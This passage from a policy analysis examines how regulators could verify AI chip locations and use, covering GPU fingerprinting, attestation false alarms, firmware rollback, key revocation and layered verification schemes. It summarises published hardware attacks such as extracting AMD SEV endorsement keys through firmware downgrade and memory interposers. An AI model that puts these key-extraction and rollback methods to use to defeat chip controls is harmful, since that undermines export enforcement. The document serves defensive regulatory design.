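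A return request is a good way to catch the decoy in Johor, because the owner couldn't pass off the small computer holding the stolen key as a GPU. Embassy staff could plug the chip into their own computer, disconnect it from any network, and ask it to sign a nonce, which would also rule out a relay. They should then have it run a demanding computation, in case the owner had put the stolen key into a replica.

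However, the deadline may be too generous. A flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes less than six hours, so a smuggler might bring one chip back in time. Requiring the owner to use an established courier, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, would make this riskier, because the courier would have a record of where it collected the parcel. Requesting several chips at once would also help. But a successful return shows only that the owner could produce the chip, not that nobody has copied the key, since copying a key doesn't change the original.

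GPU fingerprinting could add a test that doesn't depend on a key. Tee and Happel ran their program on 24 H200s, 10 times per GPU for each of two seeds. They registered eight runs from each set of 10 and tried to match the other two. Matching with a single run succeeded 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Matching with two runs succeeded every time, but with so few GPUs the interval still extends down to 98.5%.

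If the true figure were 98.5%, checking 100,000 honest chips would produce about 1,500 wrong answers. The test also involved identifying which of 24 GPUs had produced a fingerprint, and a larger fleet would contain more near-matches. Tee and Happel expect a regulator would need to collect more fingerprints from each chip to keep accuracy high. They found that the same GPU occasionally produced quite different fingerprints, and they had not yet tested the effects of transport or restarts.

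A regulator would also have to register each chip before it was sold, or at least before the owner could swap it, so the method would be of limited use for chips already in data centres. It might work better at an embassy than over the internet, because an owner who speeds up the program to disguise a chip's location gains nothing when the regulator already has the chip. An attacker could still, in principle, fake the fingerprint. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who had learned to fake the known ones might still be caught by a new one.

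### CSET's assessment

CSET is less optimistic about returns. It compared five kinds of location check and asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, only physical inspections and delay-based checks currently meet all four criteria, and the others, including mail-in inspections, fall short on security. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of random returns as "high". The disagreement probably depends on how well the staff who receive a chip could recognise a fake, and on whether the deadline prevents an owner from fetching the real one from abroad.

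CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks did. That ranking can't hold if an owner has stolen the keys of every diverted chip, because delay-based checks would then detect none of those chips, however much the regulator spent. But no one is publicly known to have stolen such a key from a data-centre GPU, while Tavenner cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. For now, most smugglers subject to delay-based checks would be able to move a sticker but not extract a key.

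CSET concluded in September 2026 that location checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost and would help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It recommended delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up the leads, and argued that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. Its emphasis on leads seems right, because a good lead can reduce 3,000 inspections to 29.

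Leads and random samples both start from the chips a regulator knows about. Avellar and Grunewald mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country. A chip regulator that only visited registered data centres could miss secret ones in the same way.

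### False alarms

Chips that nobody has tampered with can also fail attestation. Some of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs can repair faulty memory during diagnostics by setting fuses that permanently disable the faulty channels. The GPU can then work normally without going back to the factory, but the repair changes the measurements it reports. Nvidia warned that drivers before version 550.127.05 didn't recognise this change as legitimate, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation with a message about mismatched measurements. It listed five affected driver versions and told customers to upgrade.

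This was presumably a nuisance for a cloud customer. It would be a harder problem for a regulator, because an attack like Kate's on the CMP 170HX might also leave unexpected fuse settings. The regulator would accuse honest owners if it treated every such mismatch as tampering, and cheats could claim a memory repair if it excused them all. It would need Nvidia's repair records, or a verifier that could distinguish a disabled memory channel from any other change.

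The sampling formula also applies to false alarms. If 1% of honest chips fail a check, 300 checks of an honest fleet have a 95% chance of producing at least one alarm. A regulator that treated any alarm as proof of cheating would therefore accuse almost every operator, honest or not.

Suppose 100 chips in a fleet of 100,000 are altered, and a check flags 90% of altered chips and 1% of unaltered ones. It will flag 90 altered chips and about 1,000 unaltered ones, so only 8% of the flagged chips will be altered. If the regulator repeats the check on the flagged chips and the errors are independent, it will flag about 81 altered chips and 10 unaltered ones, so 89% of the chips flagged twice will be altered.

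Repeating the check works for random errors, such as a network delay or a noisy fingerprint, but not for the memory repairs, because a repaired GPU with an old driver fails every time. The second check therefore has to be different, such as rerunning the test with an updated driver, looking at the repair records, or asking to see the chip.

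## Which failures can be repaired, and which must a regime live with?

A regulator's options for fixing a flaw depend mostly on where the flaw is. The regulator can correct its own verifier software on its own. For a firmware flaw, the manufacturer has to write a patch and the owner has to install it. A flaw in silicon may be impossible to patch.

| Where the flaw is | Repair | Who must cooperate | What remains broken |
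|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier software | Correct it and recheck stored reports | Nobody outside the regulator | Decisions based on false reports, such as licences already issued |
| Updatable firmware | Patch it, block the old version, change the keys and revoke the old ones | The manufacturer and every owner | Chips whose owners refuse the update |
| Boot ROM or fuses | Sometimes a workaround in other early code; otherwise new chips | The manufacturer and every owner | Often every chip already sold |
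| One chip's identity key | Revoke its certificate and replace the chip | The manufacturer and every verifier | The old chip still computes, unless it needs a licence |
| Authority key that signs firmware | Switch to a spare key and retire the old one in the fuses | The manufacturer and every owner | Chips with no spare key, or whose owners refuse |
| Authority key that certifies devices | Reject its certificates and issue new ones to chips in the production records | The manufacturer and every verifier | Nothing on the chips, if the records are accurate |
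| Authority key that signs licences | Switch every chip to a spare public key | Every owner | Chips that still trust the old key |

The theft of a key that certifies devices is one of the easier failures to repair, even though it sounds like the worst. The chips' own private keys are still secret, so the manufacturer can certify the same chips again under a new authority key, and the owners don't have to do anything. A stolen licence-signing key is much harder to repair, because an owner who benefits from the theft has to cooperate with the repair.

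A single leaked identity key costs one chip. When a GPU's certificate chain has been revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. That advice doesn't scale to a class break. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND paper, calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. (Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate they cite.)

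Some silicon flaws are easier to repair. AMD fixed EntrySign by having its security processor install a better signature check before the main cores could load a patch. Nvidia had no such option for the Tegra X1 consoles already on sale.

### Four steps to recover from a firmware flaw

Suppose version 6 of a chip's firmware has a flaw that lets the owner run their own code and copy the attestation key. A full recovery takes four steps:

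1. **Patch.** The manufacturer signs a corrected version 7, and the owner installs it.
2. **Block rollback.** The chip raises a minimum version number stored in its fuses, and from then on it refuses version 6.
3. **Change the keys.** The chip derives a new attestation key tied to version 7, and the new key's certificate names that version.
4. **Revoke.** Verifiers stop accepting keys and reports from version 6.

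Leaving out any one of these gives the owner a way around the others:

| Step left out | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|
| Patch | Use the flaw directly |
| Block rollback | Reinstall version 6 and get past any limit that its firmware enforces |
| Change the keys | Copy the key under version 6, then use it to sign false reports about version 7 |
| Revoke | Keep using the version 6 key, as if the chip had never had an update |

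A regulator that only wants trustworthy evidence could manage without blocking rollback. If an owner reinstalls version 6, the chip goes back to its version 6 key, which verifiers reject. Enforcing a use limit does require blocking rollback, because a chip can compute even if verifiers reject its reports.

Blocking rollback also creates a problem for honest owners. If version 7 crashes under heavy load, they can't go back to version 6 while they wait for version 8. And the block doesn't stop an owner from staying on version 6 by never installing version 7, because the chip raises its minimum allowed version only as part of the update.

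### The 2019 attack on AMD's SEV

AMD's first Epyc server processors, code-named Naples, show what can happen when a manufacturer completes only the first step. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, studied how these processors attest virtual machines protected by SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. A flaw in how the operating system of AMD's security processor checked signatures let an attacker load modified SEV firmware. AMD had already released patched versions.

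The patches didn't help much, because the boot ROM accepted any firmware version that AMD had ever signed. An attacker could reinstall the flawed version on a patched server and use it to load their own code. On some motherboards, this didn't require physical access. Buhren and colleagues extracted the Chip Endorsement Key, which serves as a device identity key, from three Epyc processors.

AMD derived that key only from a secret in the fuses, so it stayed the same across firmware versions for the life of the processor. Someone who had copied the key could still use it after installing the latest firmware. Customers could set a minimum version for SEV, but the SEV firmware did the comparison itself, so modified firmware could report any version.

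A stolen key also threatened servers that had no flaw. When a cloud operator moves a protected virtual machine to another server, the first server checks that the second is a genuine AMD machine and then encrypts the virtual machine's memory for it. Buhren and colleagues described how an attacker with a key from any one Epyc processor could pose as the second server and decrypt that memory.

AMD had a way to block the old firmware. It told the researchers that it couldn't update the boot ROM, but that an update could change the fuses to make the processor require firmware signed with a different key. AMD could then have re-signed its current firmware, and every older version would have stopped working. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Re-signing wouldn't have been enough, because keys that attackers had already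 copied would have stayed valid.

They proposed tying the key to the firmware instead. A key derivation function (KDF) turns a secret and some other input into a new secret, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards. The proposal uses it three times:

secret 1 = KDF(operating system version, fused secret)

secret 2 = KDF(SEV firmware version, secret 1)

signing key = KDF(secret 2)

Only the boot ROM can read the fused secret, and the hardware blocks access to it after the first read. The operating system receives secret 1, and the SEV firmware receives only secret 2. An attacker who takes over version 6 of the operating system gets that version's secret 1 but can't calculate version 7's. AMD's key server would issue a separate certificate for each combination of versions and could stop issuing certificates for combinations that include a flawed version.

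AMD's later processors use version-dependent keys on much the same principle. The proposal still assumes that the boot ROM reports the version correctly, and the 2021 voltage attack broke that assumption.

### Can an H100 go back to old firmware?

Nvidia's confidential computing is meant to withstand software rollback, among other attacks, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Nvidia also says it added firmware revocation and fault-injection countermeasures in the Turing and Ampere generations, which came before the H100. So the H100 probably has some way to refuse old firmware, but there seems to be no public description of how it works.

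The most specific evidence is one line in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which says that rollback to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported" for customers using these security features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later. That could mean that the GPU rejects the old firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help customers who install it.

Nvidia's debug flaw, CVE-2025-23301, affects Hopper versions up to 1.7.1. If the hardware enforces the boundary, an owner who has updated can't bring the flaw back by downgrading, but they may be able to if the boundary is only a support policy. A regulator could find out which is true by trying to downgrade a few of its own GPUs or by requiring Nvidia to disclose it.

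A verifier can also refuse old versions. NVIDIA (2025) gives version 1.8.0 as the minimum for confidential computing on the H100 and H200 in its August release notes. It lists different minimums for the H20 and H800, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, so a regulator would need a separate minimum for each model.

The H100 should recover from a firmware flaw better than Naples did, because its attestation key depends on its firmware measurements, so a chip that went back to old firmware would sign with a different key. But the identity key that certifies the attestation key never changes, so recovery depends on whether flawed firmware could have accessed it. Gu and colleagues link the identity certificate to the GSP's boot ROM, but they also report, based on Nvidia's patents, that only SEC2 can access the identity key. An update can restore trust after a firmware flaw if only boot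 ROM code can use that key, but if updatable firmware can read it, one flawed version could leak it permanently.

Nvidia also has a milder response than full revocation. Its attestation results include a warning for a certificate revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD", which in ordinary certificate practice means a suspension that the issuer can lift. A cloud customer might reasonably carry on after the warning, but a regulator would have to decide in advance whether it counts as a failure, since owners will argue that it doesn't.

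### Owners who refuse updates

An owner who wants to keep a flaw can decline to install the patch. A regulator can't install the patch remotely without the owner's help, but can make the chip's permission to operate expire.

With short-lived certificates, a verifier might accept an attestation key only if its certificate is less than 30 days old, and the manufacturer would issue new certificates only for current firmware. An owner who refused a firmware update would soon be unable to attest, but the chip would still compute, so someone would have to impose a penalty. If the chip instead needed a short-lived licence to run, it would stop when the licence expired, and no one would have to impose a separate penalty.

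The longest that a refusing owner can keep using a flaw is then:

longest exposure = time to release a patch + time allowed to install it + licence length

AMD took 83 days after Google reported EntrySign to give customers a fix. If owners then had two weeks to install it and licences lasted 30 days, the exposure would be 127 days. Cutting the licences to seven days would only reduce it to 104 days, because most of the delay comes before the fix is available. The regulator could stop renewing licences as soon as it heard about the flaw, but that would shut down every honest owner's chips for nearly three months.

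All of this assumes that the licence check still works. If the flaw is in the part of the chip that writes reports, and a separate circuit enforces the licence, the owner has to update or lose the use of the chip. But if the flaw lets the owner skip the licence check, the expiry date has no effect, and the owner has a strong incentive to stay on the old version. The regulator then loses its best means of forcing an update when it most needs one. That is a good reason to put the licence check in a small circuit that firmware can't alter, as Petrie proposes, although a mistake in that circuit would be permanent.

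An owner might also install version 7, obtain a licence, and then go back to version 6 to use it. If changing the firmware requires a restart, this wouldn't work with Petrie's allowance, because a restart clears the allowance, but a licence kept in permanent memory would survive the restart.

Short-lived certificates help much less when an identity key is stolen. Whoever holds the key can keep renewing certificates in the chip's name until the manufacturer has a reason to refuse.

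### How often would a regulator have to do this?

Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. The count covers Intel's and AMD's products, but not Nvidia's GPUs. According to SecurityWeek, Intel had seven flaws in its own root-of-trust firmware that year. *Intel roasts AMD and Nvidia in its latest product security report*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports Intel's claim that AMD had 4.4 times as many root-of-trust firmware flaws as Intel and 1.8 times as many confidential-computing firmware flaws. These figures would be consistent with AMD having about 31 root-of-trust flaws and 11 of the 17 confidential-computing flaws, or about 42 of the 55 in total.

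Intel has an interest in this comparison, and a company that searches harder or discloses more will look worse. Intel (2026) makes similar claims for 2023 to 2025, including that AMD had seven times as many root-of-trust firmware flaws as Intel. A regulator may worry more about the 78 AMD vulnerabilities in the 2024 report for which Intel says no fix was planned.

Counts of confidential-computing flaws also leave out some hardware bugs that affect confidential computing. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* discusses five hardware vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025, some of which affect confidential computing, and attributes them to the system hardware instead of the confidential-computing firmware. A regulator would have to track many more bugs than those labelled as confidential-computing flaws. In February 2026 alone, AMD published seven advisories covering more than 50 vulnerabilities,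 19 of them in its Epyc processors, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

AI tools will probably make the list of known flaws grow faster. Google and Intel have already used AI-assisted code analysis, along with manual review and custom tools, in a five-month review of TDX, Intel's protection for confidential virtual machines. They found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses and possible improvements. These totals don't show how many the AI found or how much time it saved.

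A simple model shows why the pace matters. Suppose serious flaws come to light at random, on average n times a year, and each leaves refusing owners exposed for T years. Then:

share of the time with at least one usable flaw = 1 − e^(−nT)

| Serious flaws per year | 127 days of exposure each | 28 days of exposure each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 14% |
| 4 | 75% | 26% |
| 8 | 94% | 46% |

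The 28 days might consist of two weeks to write a patch, one to install it, and a seven-day licence. If AI doubled the rate of discovery from two a year to four, and nobody responded faster, the chips would have a usable flaw three-quarters of the time instead of half. If AI also helped manufacturers write and test patches within two weeks, the regulator would be better off than before.

That only works for firmware. Finding a boot ROM flaw faster helps the manufacturer before the chips are made, but mostly helps attackers afterward. So it would make sense to run the best available AI tools on boot ROM code before manufacture. Outsiders can do this for Caliptra but not for Nvidia's closed firmware.

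### Attacks that Intel and AMD won't fix

Vendors will not patch some failures because they consider the attacks out of scope. Intel and AMD both take this position on memory interposers, including the one Chuang and colleagues used. Intel's list of bulletins shows no update on TEE.fail after October 2025.

Nvidia's stated goals are broader, and Nertney and Mandakolathur include protection against interposers on DDR memory. But they also explain that the CPU vendors' technology protects the virtual machine's data in the server's main memory, so Nvidia's goal for that memory depends on two companies that exclude the attack from their threat models.

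Nvidia has more control over the GPU's own memory. The H100 doesn't encrypt this memory, relying on its location inside the package to protect it. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has memory chips outside the package, and Nvidia says the card encrypts the traffic to them. Encryption alone didn't stop TEE.fail, so a regulator would need to know whether the same data always produces the same ciphertext.

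The exclusions leave a regulator with a few choices:

- It can stop relying on the CPU, by checking the GPU's signed reports on its own computer. This works for identity and firmware, but not for work records that software on the CPU keeps.
- It can control physical access, using tamper-evident enclosures or cameras around the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more access for inspectors can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready.
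- It can require resistance to interposers in future servers, probably at some cost in memory capacity or speed.
- It can accept the weakness, and give less weight to any claim that an owner could fake with $1,000 of equipment.

Revoking the keys of affected CPUs wouldn't help much. TEE.fail works on fully patched machines, so a replacement CPU of the same model would have the same weakness.

### RAND's six layers

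Baker and colleagues propose checking large AI projects in six largely independent ways, only one of which depends on the AI chip's own security:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip signs records of its own work | Flaws that nobody can fix without replacing the chip |
| Network taps | Separate devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware |
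| Analogue sensors | Meters measure things such as power use, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
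| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Hard for other countries to verify |

Their case for separate devices is mainly about incentives. An AI chip has to be fast and arrive on time, and one hardware security expert told them it is "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance for security. They report that Nvidia had no bug bounty programme, and that other companies rarely offered more than $100,000 even for critical hardware flaws. A class break could be worth far more than that to an owner with $300 million of restricted chips. A power meter or network tap doesn't have to be fast. It can be simple enough for both sides to inspect and come from a supply chain the verifier trusts. A regulator can also fit it to chips already in use. If it has a flaw, replacing it should cost much less than replacing a GPU.

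Separate devices can have flaws too. Another expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, a device made to protect keys, they had managed to break it. Moving the check off the chip makes good security easier to achieve but doesn't guarantee it.

It also makes the check less exact. If power measurements are accurate to within 5%, an owner with 100,000 chips might be able to hide the work of 5,000, which is enough for a large project. Baker and colleagues accept that these methods suit situations where a small amount of undeclared computing isn't a serious problem. The methods may also need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

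Encryption also limits network taps, which are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the verifier has the key. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, data passing directly between Hopper GPUs in multi-GPU protected mode is unencrypted, but Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. This protects cloud customers but makes this kind of oversight harder.

Staff could provide evidence much sooner, since no one has to design new hardware. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, if 200 people know, and 18% if 20 know. Large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, but many of them could work on a secret model without knowing that the chips had expired licences or false locations. Even fewer would know about a class break that one engineer could run as a script.

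### Are today's chips secure enough?

Baker and colleagues expect on-chip checks to have irreparable flaws unless someone makes a major effort to improve them. But they allow that existing mechanisms might be secure enough despite their problems, and there is a reasonable case for this.

A check can be useful without stopping everyone. If evading it takes a specialist, special equipment and a few ruined chips, many smugglers will give up or make mistakes. Security can also improve over time. Baker and colleagues quote an earlier study's observation that publicly known ways to bypass the iPhone's secure boot now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for several years. The chips already have many of the necessary features, and using those features costs much less than fitting millions of sensors.

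The argument is strongest for per-device attacks and much weaker after a class break, when the check hardly raises the cost of cheating but honest owners still have to comply. Raising costs is also a more sensible aim for export controls, where the typical opponent is a smuggler, than for a treaty between states that could each pay for a laboratory.

How much an imperfect check adds also depends on what other checks the regulator has. Suppose sensors would catch 60% of violations and staff reports 40%. If all checks fail independently, these two together miss 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, and adding an on-chip check that catches half of violations reduces this to 12%. But if the sensors signed their readings with the same flawed code as the chips, one bug could defeat both.
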